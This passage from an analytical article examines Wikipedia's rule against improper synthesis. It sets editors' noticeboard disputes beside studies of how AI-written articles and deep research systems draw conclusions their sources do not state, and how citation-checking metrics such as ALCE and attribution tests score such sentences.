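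Loki's argument may well be correct, but until the newspaper article came up, the majority was defending what the synthesis clause excludes. The article helped because it connected the review, the ban and the Council's points. Even so, "members of parliament used the Council's points against the ban" isn't quite the same claim as "the Council criticised the review", and an editor relying on the article should report the first.

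Void if removed had asked several times for outside opinions, but only editors already in the dispute replied. Nobody answered a final question about whether choosing quotations from the parliamentary record was also original research.

### How far editors agree

Editors can disagree even about a few words of Latin. In March 2024 an editor called Vegan416 asked the noticeboard about a sentence that cited the philosopher Seneca for the claim that the association of mice with eating cheese "appears as early as the Roman period". Seneca had made a mock argument that a mouse is a syllable, a mouse eats cheese, and therefore a syllable eats cheese.

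The replies are in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 51*. Remsense worried that "as early as" might imply that nobody had made the association before. M.Bitton thought that Seneca had made no association, since the example would work just as well if the mouse had danced in the prairie. Blueboar was sure the sentence was not original research and thought the only question was whether the article needed it.

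Vegan416 offered to write instead that Seneca mentioned in the first century AD that "a mouse eats cheese". Remsense found no original research in this version but still wanted a secondary source to show that the remark mattered. But Vegan416 wrote in the draft's next sentence that many people today believe mice are particularly fond of cheese. A reader could easily conclude from the two sentences together that the modern belief goes back to Rome, so the rewording may not have removed that implication.

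In January 2025 editors discussed a very common kind of summary sentence. The article on the video game *BioShock*, which had Wikipedia's highest quality grade, introduced several cited criticisms with an uncited line: "Reviewers did highlight a few negative issues in BioShock, however." One editor thought the line was fine because it summarised what followed. Remsense objected only to "a few". Thebiguglyalien called it borderline, "your own original conclusion", and would accept it in a review for a lower grade but might worry about it in a review for the highest. Thebiguglyalien also warned against writing that critics "generally" disliked something because three of them did.

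Two other editors argued for about three months in 2017 over whether an article could mention that news sites had quoted PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, thousands of times. TFD said that the number implied PolitiFact was important, and that a secondary source had to make that judgment. Batternut replied that Wikipedia is full of sales figures for records, which imply success in the same way. The two never agreed on what "imply" covers.

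These cases can't show how often editors disagree overall, because people bring doubtful sentences to the noticeboard and settle easy ones elsewhere. The noticeboard also doesn't always provide a second opinion. In April 2024, four requests in a row received no reply there, although editors may have answered some of them on other pages.

Formal studies only partly show how consistently editors enforce the rule. Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, collected comments from debates between 2005 and 2022 about whether to delete articles. About 20% of the English comments cited a policy, compared with 2% of the German and Turkish ones. An annotator then read 100 English comments with the policy names removed and guessed which of 94 policies each editor had cited. The annotator was right 55% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. That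 is a good score, since some policies overlap and many comments are short, but it measures whether a reader can tell which policy an editor had in mind, not whether the editor was right to apply it.

Deletion debates also concern whole articles. In *Wikipedian Self-Governance in Action*, Beschastnikh, Kriplean and McDonald studied policy citations on articles' talk pages, which is closer to the disputes described here. But a citation still doesn't show whether other editors accepted the objection. To measure agreement on synthesis, a researcher would have to give several experienced editors the same sentences and sources and compare their independent verdicts. There seems to be no published study of that kind.

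Choosing whose verdict counts as correct would also be hard. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that editors work in such different ways that researchers can't easily define normal editing, and advises against treating one group as the norm. Sage (Wiki Ed) (2026), in *WikiAnnotate*, describes a project that pays editors with at least 1,000 edits for detailed assessments of articles. Its data could help show how consistently editors judge synthesis if several of them assess the same passages for it.

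### What 3.4 million tagged sentences can teach a model

*WikiSQE* (Ando, Sekine and Komachi, 2024) collects about 3.4 million sentences that editors had tagged in any saved version of English Wikipedia's articles up to March 2019. Editors had tagged some 2.4 million of them "Citation needed", 69,449 "Original research?" and 35,278 as not in the citation given. The tags represent editors' suspicions, and the dataset doesn't record which of them other editors upheld.

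The dataset's 153 labels include "improper synthesis", but it isn't among the 20 most common. It therefore has at most 8,465 sentences, the number for the smallest of those 20. Ando and colleagues report no separate result for it. The two larger labels probably include many cases of synthesis, mixed with plain inventions and misread sources.

Ando and colleagues trained language models to tell tagged sentences from untagged ones. They measured success with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that really had the tag, with recall, the share of tagged sentences that the model flagged:

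F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each test had 500 tagged and 500 untagged sentences. A model that flagged 500 sentences, 450 of them correctly, would have 90% precision, 90% recall and an F1 of 90. Flagging every sentence would give 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 67. One model scored 89.9 on "Original research?" and 75.2 on "Not in citation given", so its second score is not far above what it would get by flagging everything.

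The untagged sentences were a random sample from Wikipedia, filtered for length and format like the tagged ones. Nobody had checked them against their sources. Some may contain original research that no editor noticed, but many are probably routine statements about where someone was born or who won a match. A model can therefore do well by learning that tagged sentences tend to argue, explain or praise. That may be why "Original research?" was the easier label to predict, since a sentence that misreports its source can look like any other.

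Repeated text may also have raised the scores. Ando and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but the dataset still has sentences that differ by only a few words because they come from successive versions of the same article. If one such sentence was in the training data and another in the test data, the model could have classified the second correctly without learning anything general about original research.

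The more basic problem is that the model's input doesn't include the sources. Suppose two articles contain the same sentence claiming that the closure drove unemployment in Harwick to 9%. One cites a regional economist who wrote that, and the other cites only the two original sources. The model must give the same answer for both articles, so it must be wrong about one of them, no matter how many examples it was trained on.

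A model like this could still help a person choose which sentences to check first, but its scores make that look easier than it is. Ando and colleagues estimate that "Citation needed", one of the most common tags, appears on only 0.02% of all sentences. The model with 90% precision and recall wrongly flagged 50 of the 500 untagged sentences. At those rates, it would catch 180 of the 200 tagged sentences in a million ordinary ones, and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

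### Using the rule to win an argument

Editors complain that colleagues use these rules to remove text they dislike. In *No original research/Archive 35*, from the policy's talk page, someone complains that an editor rejected every source for an article on allegations of state terrorism by the United States unless it contained the exact words "state terrorism". In *Verifiability/Archive 77*, from the verifiability policy's talk page, someone complains that an experienced editor removed tagged text that nobody doubted, without first looking for a source, but concedes that a strict reading of the policy allowed this.

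The complaint has some merit because challenging a sentence takes a minute, while finding a source for it can take an afternoon. An editor who challenges only one side's sentences can slant an article while following the rule every time. The verifiability policy warns against concentrating on material from one point of view, but it is hard to prove from a single removal that an editor is doing this.

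Defenders of the rule reply that a good source settles the matter, whatever the challenger's motives, and sometimes it does. In April 2017 someone wrote to the noticeboard that Ron Popeil, an American inventor and television salesman, had received a lifetime achievement award in 2001, not in 2013 as the article stated. "I know, because I was having dinner with him," the person explained. Like the account of the editor who met Stephen Hawking over a beer, this recollection could not be cited. Another editor found the date on the website of the trade association that gave the award, corrected the article and cited the site.

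The reply works less well when editors disagree about what the source means. In early 2025 an editor, Pob3qu3, wanted Wikipedia to state that about 32% of Mexicans were white, citing *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. According to TiggerJay, who opposed this, the encyclopedia's chart for 2012 had 62% of the population as mestizo (of mixed ancestry), 7% as Amerindian and 31% as "other". Its text described Mexicans of European heritage as a significant part of the remainder, and Pob3qu3 took this group to be nearly all of the remainder. The argument ran for more than a week and turned to accusations that people were secretly using several accounts. The source had no figure for white Mexicans, so to get one from "other" an editor had to assume how many people in that group were not white.

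## Where AI-written summaries add conclusions

AI models make many of the mistakes that editors argue about on the noticeboard, and a few that people seldom make, such as citing a report that doesn't exist. Researchers who count these mistakes often combine several kinds in one figure. If someone reports that two-thirds of AI-written articles failed a check, readers can't tell how many contained improper synthesis unless they know what counted as a failure.

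### Four faults

Suppose a model writes about Harwick from the two sources on the mill and on unemployment. Its cited sentences could have any of four faults:

- An invented source. The model cites a 2021 report by the Harwick Chamber of Commerce, which published no such report.
- An unsupported citation. The model writes that the mill employed 900 people at its peak and cites Source 1, which gives only the date of the closure and the number of jobs lost.
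- An overgeneralisation. The model writes that unemployment rose sharply in mill towns and cites Source 2, which covers only Harwick.
- Improper synthesis. The model writes that the closure drove unemployment to 9% and cites both sources.

A reviewer can detect an invented source by searching for it, and an unsupported citation by reading the cited page. Overgeneralisation takes more care to spot, because most of the sentence matches the source and the reviewer has to compare how many people, places or years each one covers. Improper synthesis is the easiest to miss in a hurry, because the reviewer finds each part of the claim in a source and may not check whether any source connects them.

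A strict reviewer can also misclassify the added causal link. Neither source contains the claim that the closure drove unemployment to 9%, so someone who checks the footnotes one at a time could record two unsupported citations. That verdict is fair, but it doesn't show how to repair the sentence. An editor has to remove the claim about 900 workers unless someone finds a source for it, but can keep both facts about Harwick and cut only the causal link.

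### Editors review STORM's articles

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that researches a topic on the web and writes an article about it. In STORM, a language model plays both a Wikipedia writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web searches. The system turns the answers into an outline, then writes each section from the sources that best match its headings. It collected about 100 sources per topic, and GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote the articles.

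Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year's experience, reviewed articles on 20 topics. For each topic, two editors compared STORM's article with one from a simpler system that also searched the web and worked from an outline. They scored both articles from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including verifiability, which they judged by Wikipedia's standard of "verifiable with no original research".

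The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons, mostly because it was better organised and covered more. But STORM averaged 3.80 for verifiability, against 3.85 for the simpler system, a difference well within chance. Of the 14 comparisons that STORM lost, Shao and colleagues set aside three in which the editor's preference contradicted the editor's own scores. STORM scored lower for verifiability in more than half of the remaining 11. They traced the low scores to unverifiable connections between two pieces of information or between a piece of information and the topic.

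Shao and colleagues counted 11 mentions of a "red herring fallacy, associating unrelated sources" in editors' written comments on STORM's articles. Only emotional or biased wording came up more often, with 12 mentions. An editor who reviewed the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor, which hit East Asia in 2022, objected to its use of American polling and wrote that links to climate change "shouldn't be made unless explicitly connected by the source". This standard is nearly the same as Wikipedia's synthesis clause. Mentioning global warming beside the typhoon implies that warming caused or strengthened this particular storm. Scientists do publish such judgments about individual storms, so a source making that connection could exist.

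Not all of the 11 mentions are cases of improper synthesis. In another comment in the group, an editor complains of a long digression about the rock band KISS in an article on the 2022 Australian Football League final. The digression is irrelevant, but it doesn't imply a conclusion. In a third comment, an editor notes only that some sources "aren't directly related". The editors may also have missed some cases, because nobody asked them to check every sentence for improper synthesis. They often disagreed, too. Agreement between their verifiability scores was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

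Shao and colleagues also used a small language model to check whether citations supported STORM's sentences, and about 85% passed. One of the researchers then read all the rejected sentences in ten articles and sorted the real errors into three groups. The most common was "improper inferential linking", and the other two were inaccurate paraphrases and irrelevant sources.

Their example of improper inferential linking comes from an article on Lahaina, Hawaii. STORM wrote that religion had remained "the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina" throughout the town's history, citing a page about Hawaiian religion that never mentions Lahaina. Like the editor who applied the Harvard manual to Jones, STORM applied a general source to a case the source doesn't discuss. An irrelevant source is easier to spot. An article on LK-99, a material some researchers had claimed was a room-temperature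 superconductor, compared its performance with the graphics of the video game *Battlefield 2042* and cited a guide to the game's settings.

This analysis is the closest the study comes to counting improper synthesis, but the researcher read only sentences that the small model had rejected. The researcher therefore did not check any sentence that the model accepted because its sources, taken together, seemed to support it. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the frequencies are weak evidence about current models.

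### Invented sources and failed verification

Wiki Education is a non-profit that brings new editors to Wikipedia, many of them university students. Its January 2026 post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes how it ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

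Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about a dozen, cited invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds of the articles cited real sources that looked relevant but still failed verification. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

Wiki Education counted invented sources separately but grouped the other three faults together: plain unsupported citations, overgeneralised sentences, and conclusions the model drew from two sources. In all three, the claim isn't in the cited source. Most of the failures may have been plain unsupported citations, but we can't confirm this from the published figures. Staff also reviewed only flagged articles. Without a similar check of unflagged ones, nobody can tell how much worse the AI text was than the students' own writing, which surely contained some bad citations too.

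The problem seems to have changed with newer models, but not gone away. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 panel where the organization's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. Ross added that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the panel that he could always find some failure of verifiability in text that Pangram had flagged. That is striking, although a determined reader could probably find a bad citation in a lot of human writing too.

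According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education now removes flagged text from live articles and asks whoever added it to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it. This is a good test for improper synthesis if staff require a single paragraph that contains the whole claim. If they accept one paragraph about the Harwick mill's closure and another about unemployment, the claim that the closure drove unemployment to 9% could pass.

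### Editorialising and overgeneralising

Journalists have run tests that come closer to measuring implied conclusions. For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, extended the test to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

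The journalists also scored editorialising, in which an assistant adds a judgment that its source doesn't make. In an answer that drew on BBC reporting about the Middle East, Perplexity wrote that Iran had at first shown "restraint" and called Israel's actions "aggressive". Those words imply a judgment, as "but" and "only" do in the United Nations example. But an assistant can editorialise about a single fact from one source, and it can combine two sources into a new conclusion in a neutral tone. The editorialising score therefore doesn't show whether improper synthesis is common.

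Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for results stated more broadly than in the originals. For instance, a model might turn "the drug helped most patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients", or into advice to prescribe it. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people, and prompting the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

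Each of these summaries had one source, so the study doesn't measure how models combine sources, but it does suggest one way improper synthesis could begin. A model might read that several mills closed and unemployment rose in those towns, and generalise this to "mill closures raise unemployment". It could then apply that rule to Harwick, making a connection between Source 1 and Source 2 that neither states. The rule may never appear in the finished text, where a reviewer could question it.

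### Tracing errors through a research system

A deep research system is an AI agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Inside it, several agents usually share the work, and each may summarise another's summary. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three such systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

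Roughly speaking, a searcher in these systems condenses web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. Some systems have a separate agent for planning or for drafting chapters. Hirsch and colleagues took sentences from the finished reports that lacked proper support and worked backwards. At each agent, a judging model compared the sentence with what that agent had received and looked for four errors:

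- Hallucination, where nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance, where the support came from material that had no citation.
- Uncited output, where the agent dropped the citations altogether.
- Insufficient citations, where the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

If the judging model found no error, it moved to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage and repeated the check, until it found an error or reached an original web page.

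In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with a researcher and 0.4% with a searcher. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% and the agent that drafted chapters caused the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator caused all of them. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in reports from AI-Q, 11% in those from MS-Agent and 95% in those from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. Its orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

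The researchers also sampled each agent's output, including output that never reached a report. Agents that summarised one page at a time did best, making mistakes in 0.9% of summary sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search tool, which summarises all the pages found for a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences, and AI-Q's researcher did so in 70.8%. This is only weak evidence that models make mistakes when they combine documents, because the agents ran on different models and the researchers counted missing citations as mistakes along with false claims.

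Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the web pages in place of the researchers' notes. The share of sentences with proper support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the true gain could be small. A person checking a report by hand can still compare it with the original pages instead of the system's intermediate summaries.

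The study has no category for improper synthesis. Its instructions to the judging model allow "multi-hop reasoning across documents", so a derived conclusion should pass as correct even if no document states it. "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" should count as a hallucination, alongside TrajectoryKit's made-up statistics. But the instructions also let the model rate a statement as fully supported when the documents support "most information" in it, and a sentence that joins two accurate facts with an unsupported "because" might meet that standard.

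One of the study's examples shows how easily a reviewer could make the opposite mistake. A researcher agent in AI-Q wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but failed to cite. The sentence needed another footnote, but a reviewer who had seen only the press release would probably have taken the percentage for the agent's own calculation and called it original research.

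The judging model agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of 50 test sentences, so some of the labels used to calculate these percentages must be wrong. These errors matter less when comparing two systems whose percentages are far apart than when judging any one sentence.

### No study isolates improper synthesis

None of these studies, and seemingly no other published study, reports how often a model combines supported facts into a conclusion that no source states. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) names "unverifiable inference" as a recurring failure of deep research systems but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The paper does offer a plausible cause of bad citations. Search tools find passages on a similar topic, so a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom can bring up any paper that mentions both, including one that found no benefit.

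The table shows how each study would probably have recorded the Harwick sentence "the closure drove unemployment to 9%".

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where the Harwick sentence would go |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, editors' comments | Digressions, unrelated sources and unsupported links, together | Unrelated sources, if an editor mentioned it |
| Shao and colleagues, rejected sentences | Improper links, bad paraphrases and irrelevant sources | Improper links, if the small model rejected it |
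| Wiki Education | Invented sources, and information missing from the cited source | Failed verification |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Several problems, including accuracy, sourcing and editorialising | Accuracy or editorialising, depending on the journalist |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Findings stated too broadly | Nowhere |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Unsupported content and three citation errors | Hallucination |

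These figures can't be meaningfully added or averaged, because some researchers counted sentences, others counted whole articles or answers, and Wiki Education started from text that a detector had already flagged. The evidence shows that models combine sources improperly and that experienced editors notice when they do, but it can't support an estimate such as "one AI-written sentence in twenty".

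### Wikipedia bans AI-written article text

In November 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a short guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against using large language models to write new articles "from scratch". Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026, the editors replaced it with a ban on using the models to generate or rewrite any article text. The vote was 44 to 2, although Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* reported it as 40 to 2.

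Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models explains the ban in one sentence, stating that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". It doesn't single out improper synthesis or cite any figures. Workload was another reason. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that reports to administrators increasingly concerned AI text and that "editors were being overwhelmed". By October, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) was describing the ban as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus", a goal that would justify excluding even accurate AI text.

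One of the guideline's two exceptions lets editors use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The first version allowed "refinements", but within a week Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the wording as "basic copyedits". The narrower wording is safer because a model asked to refine two choppy sentences about the Harwick mill and unemployment might well join them with "as a result", which improves the style but adds a causal claim. The guideline also includes a general warning that a model can change a text's meaning until the cited sources no longer support it.

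The other exception is for editors translating from another language's Wikipedia who know that language well enough. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires anyone who stores a raw machine translation on a draft page to tag it for review by a person skilled in both languages. Wikipedia's essay on large language models calls the overall policy a "near-blanket ban".

Editors still have to decide which text came from a model. Some people's writing resembles a model's, so the guideline requires more evidence than style before anyone imposes sanctions. It also advises editors to check whether the text follows the content policies. Editors can remove a sentence for improper synthesis whether a person or a model wrote it.

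### What AI Cleanup's volunteers see

Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, founded in 2023, do much of this checking. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how they look for suspicious wording, then compare the text with its sources and editing history. Ellia Lebleu, one of the group's founders, said that models often cite a real source but misdescribe it. For example, AI-written passages in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French sources, but both were off-topic, and the French one was about a different species. Another volunteer has built an AI tool to find such mismatches, but Lebleu said it also makes mistakes.

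The volunteers' list of typical AI phrases, in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, is more useful for finding added conclusions than the beetle article, which had unsupported citations. The guide warns of statements that inflate a subject's importance, with phrases such as "setting the stage for", "reflects broader" and "key turning point". Models often put these phrases at the end of a sentence, after the sourced fact, so the footnote may seem to cover them too. An older version of the guide adds that models "often inaccurately attribute their own superficial analyses to the source".

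Suppose a model writes that the Harwick mill closed in 2019 with the loss of 400 jobs, "marking a key turning point for the town". Source 1 supports the closure and the job losses, but the model added the opinion that they marked a turning point. That opinion is original research but not improper synthesis, because it doesn't combine sources. The sentence would be improper synthesis if it instead ended "reflecting the broader decline of the textile industry" and also cited a history of that industry. The industry may have declined, but neither source attributes this closure to the decline, and the owner might have shut a profitable mill to sell the land.

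STORM's articles had the same problem in 2024. One reviewer complained that the Lahaina article used the word "significant" 17 times and made unsupported claims about political importance. The article on Taylor Hawkins, the Foo Fighters drummer, ended a section by saying he had left "an indelible mark on rock music", with a citation. "Indelible mark" is on the volunteers' list, but a critic may have written something similar about Hawkins, so a reviewer would have to check the cited source before removing the phrase.

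People write such phrases too. Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, republished part of the guide because it could help undergraduates improve their own essays. The phrases are therefore weak evidence that a model wrote something, but they are good places to look for claims that no source made. A reviewer can cross out the phrase and see what information the sentence loses. If it loses a judgment about causes, importance or a wider trend, the reviewer should check that the source makes that judgment and doesn't just confirm the fact before the comma.

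## Checking each statement against its citations

Researchers who compare AI systems may have tens of thousands of cited claims to check, so they usually leave the checking to a model. The procedure is nearly always the same:

1. Split the text into statements, often one per sentence.
2. Attach to each statement the citations that belong to it.
3. Fetch the cited pages.
4. Have a model judge whether the pages support the statement.
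5. Average the verdicts.

The last step, calculating the percentage of supported statements, counts every statement equally. A report with 99 supported sentences and one unsupported claim, that the mill's closure drove unemployment to 9%, would score 99% even if that claim was its main finding.

The fourth step matters more because it involves a choice that is easy to overlook. If a statement cites two sources, the model can check it against both together for a single verdict (a joint check) or against each source alone (a separate check). The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same statement, and neither matches Wikipedia's rule.

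### The "according to" test

Much of this work goes back to Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework from Google that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) described in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to P, the part or parts of the source material offered as support, if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

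Before applying the test, the evaluator has to spell out what the statement means in context. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers "25 years old". The statement to test is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this kind of paraphrase an explicature. It has to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, so it leaves out anything the original merely suggests.

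The source paragraph in this example gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, but not his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the statement as attributable, so a statement can pass their test even if the reader has to work it out from the source. They also allow reasoning across several parts of the source. In one example, the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) add up to 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. They list this as a difficult case because the listener has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

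The derived conclusion about Harwick is "Unemployment was higher the year after the closure than the year before it". For the test, it becomes "According to Source 1 and Source 2, unemployment in Harwick was higher the year after the mill closed than the year before it." A listener who takes this sentence literally should agree, because it follows from the two sources. The hint that the closure caused the rise doesn't affect the result, because the sentence would be true even if the closure hadn't caused it.

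In ordinary English, though, "according to the two reports" suggests that at least one of them compares unemployment before and after the closure, but neither does. Naming one source at a time makes the error obvious, while a reader who sees both named together may miss it. "According to Source 2, unemployment was higher the year after the closure" is wrong because Source 2 doesn't mention a closure.

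The instructions for human annotators are stricter than the formal definition. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, and to reject any output that misrepresents its source because it is "misleadingly worded" or lacks important context. An annotator who noticed the hint about the mill could reject the sentence on those grounds, while one who followed the definition should accept it. Five annotators judged each example, but the study can't show which verdict most of them would reach, because each output came from one document, one fact or one table with its description, so nobody had to combine separate sources.

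"Misleadingly worded" is the framework's closest equivalent to Wikipedia's "reach or imply". It is also the hardest part to automate.

### ALCE's recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the listener with a model. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from a large collection of 100-word passages and can cite up to three of them after each sentence. An entailment model then judges the citations. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the model finds that the text entails statement s, and φ(text, s) = 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C:

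recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

This is a joint check. The average over all statements is the citation recall of the answer. (It is a different measure from the recall in the tests on tagged Wikipedia sentences.)

Precision applies to each citation c, and is meant to expose padding:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

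When a statement passes the recall test, a citation gets a point if it supports the whole statement alone, or if the other citations don't support the whole statement without it. Gao and colleagues didn't require the smallest possible set of citations, because people often cite two good sources for an important claim.

The formula can still give sensible citations a low score. Suppose two newspapers reported the closure, and a writer cites both, along with Source 2, for "The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year". Neither newspaper supports the whole sentence, and if either one is removed, the remaining citations still support it, so the formula counts both newspapers as irrelevant. Precision is one in three, even though the sentence needs one of the newspapers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula overlooks partial support.

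Human judges agreed with ALCE on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. For recall, both the judges and the model checked whether all the cited passages together fully supported the sentence. Their agreement therefore shows that a model can do this joint check roughly as people do, but not that the check can find conclusions the writer added.

The agreement may also not hold for derived conclusions, since Gao and colleagues note that their questions don't cover harder cases such as multi-step reasoning. A weak entailment model might reject the before-and-after sentence about Harwick, as a strict editor would, but only because it failed to work out which years were meant.

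Choosing answers by their ALCE score makes the score less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest measured citation recall. On one set of questions, measured recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by humans rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so about half of the measured improvement came from the way recall was measured.

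*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an ALCE test in which Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations, and a much smaller model then replaced the citations with its own without changing the text of the answers. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%.

That is reasonable for a measure of citations, but it limits what the measure can show about conclusions. The before-and-after sentence about Harwick has a recall of 0 when its footnote cites only Source 2. Adding Source 1 improves the footnote and raises recall to 1, but neither source makes the comparison.

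### Scoring the Harwick sentences

The table shows the results of both kinds of check on the five sentences from the invented town. It assumes an ideal judge who takes each sentence literally and reads "year" as calendar year. A sentence passes the separate check if at least one of its cited sources supports all of it.

| Sentence | Cited | Joint check | Separate check | Strict editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
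| The mill closed in 2019 and 400 jobs went. | Source 1 | Pass | Pass | Keep |
| Unemployment rose four points from 2018 to 2020. | Source 2 | Pass | Pass | Keep |
| The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year. | Both | Pass | Fail | Remove if it stands alone |
| The closure drove unemployment to 9%. | Both | Fail | Fail | Remove |
| Unemployment was higher the year after the closure than the year before it. | Both | Pass | Fail | Remove |

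ALCE would give this text a recall of 80%, since four of the five sentences pass the joint check. The text has eight citations, and only the two on "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" score zero, so precision is 75%. If the writer deleted that sentence, both scores would rise to 100%, even though the text would still contain two sentences that a strict editor would remove.

The last sentence in the table gets full marks. The two sources together entail it, so recall is 1. Removing either citation would break that support, because Source 1 has no unemployment figures and Source 2 doesn't mention the mill, so neither citation counts as irrelevant.

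Suppose an editor replaces that sentence with "Unemployment was higher in 2020 than in 2018", which drops the hint about the mill, but forgets to delete the footnote to Source 1. That footnote is now irrelevant, so precision falls to 50% even though the sentence has improved. Deleting the footnote would fix this, but the formula has a broader problem. Two citations both get full marks if each source supplies a piece that the other lacks, which is true of improper synthesis as well as of well-cited compound sentences.

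The separate check agrees with the strict editor on all five sentences, but it also rejects some harmless ones. One example is "Harwick has a railway station and a medieval church", with one source for the station and another for the church. No reader would conclude that the two buildings are connected, and Wikipedia's advice on combining sources allows such sentences. The separate check rejects the sentence because neither source mentions both buildings, and an encyclopedia that passed this check everywhere would be tedious to read.

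A separate check also misses some cases of improper synthesis. In the annual report example, "The company cut its safety staff, and accidents rose" passes because a single document contains both facts.

Running both checks is more useful than running only one. A statement that passes the joint check but fails the separate one must depend on a combination of sources, so a person can read through a list of these statements for added meaning. The list would include the station and the church but not the annual report, and it would be much shorter than the full text. It would also leave out "The closure drove unemployment to 9%", which fails both checks and would be grouped with the other unsupported statements, including invented figures and misread sources.

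### One source at a time

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the separate check to evaluate deep research systems. A judging model compares each claim with each of its sources and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They report the average of these scores and the share of claim-source pairs with full support.

If the judge treats a source that covers half a sentence as partial support, the last three Harwick sentences each get two zeros. So does the sentence about the station and the church, which means a false causal claim gets the same score as a harmless list. Across the five Harwick sentences, two of the eight pairs have full support, or 25%. ALCE's recall for the same text is 80%, so it makes no sense to compare percentages between the two evaluations.

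Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in August and early September 2025. When each statement was paired with a source it cited, the source fully supported the statement in 71% of pairs for OpenAI's system, 69% for Qwen's, 56% for Perplexity's and 55% for Gemini's. The remaining pairs aren't necessarily errors. Some may come from accurate sentences that cited two sources, each supporting only part of the sentence.

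This check is also less strict than "one source at a time" suggests. The judge's instructions allow it to accept a statement reached "through reasonable inference from multiple information points in the web content", so it could pass even an explicit causal claim about the company's safety cuts if it found the inference reasonable.

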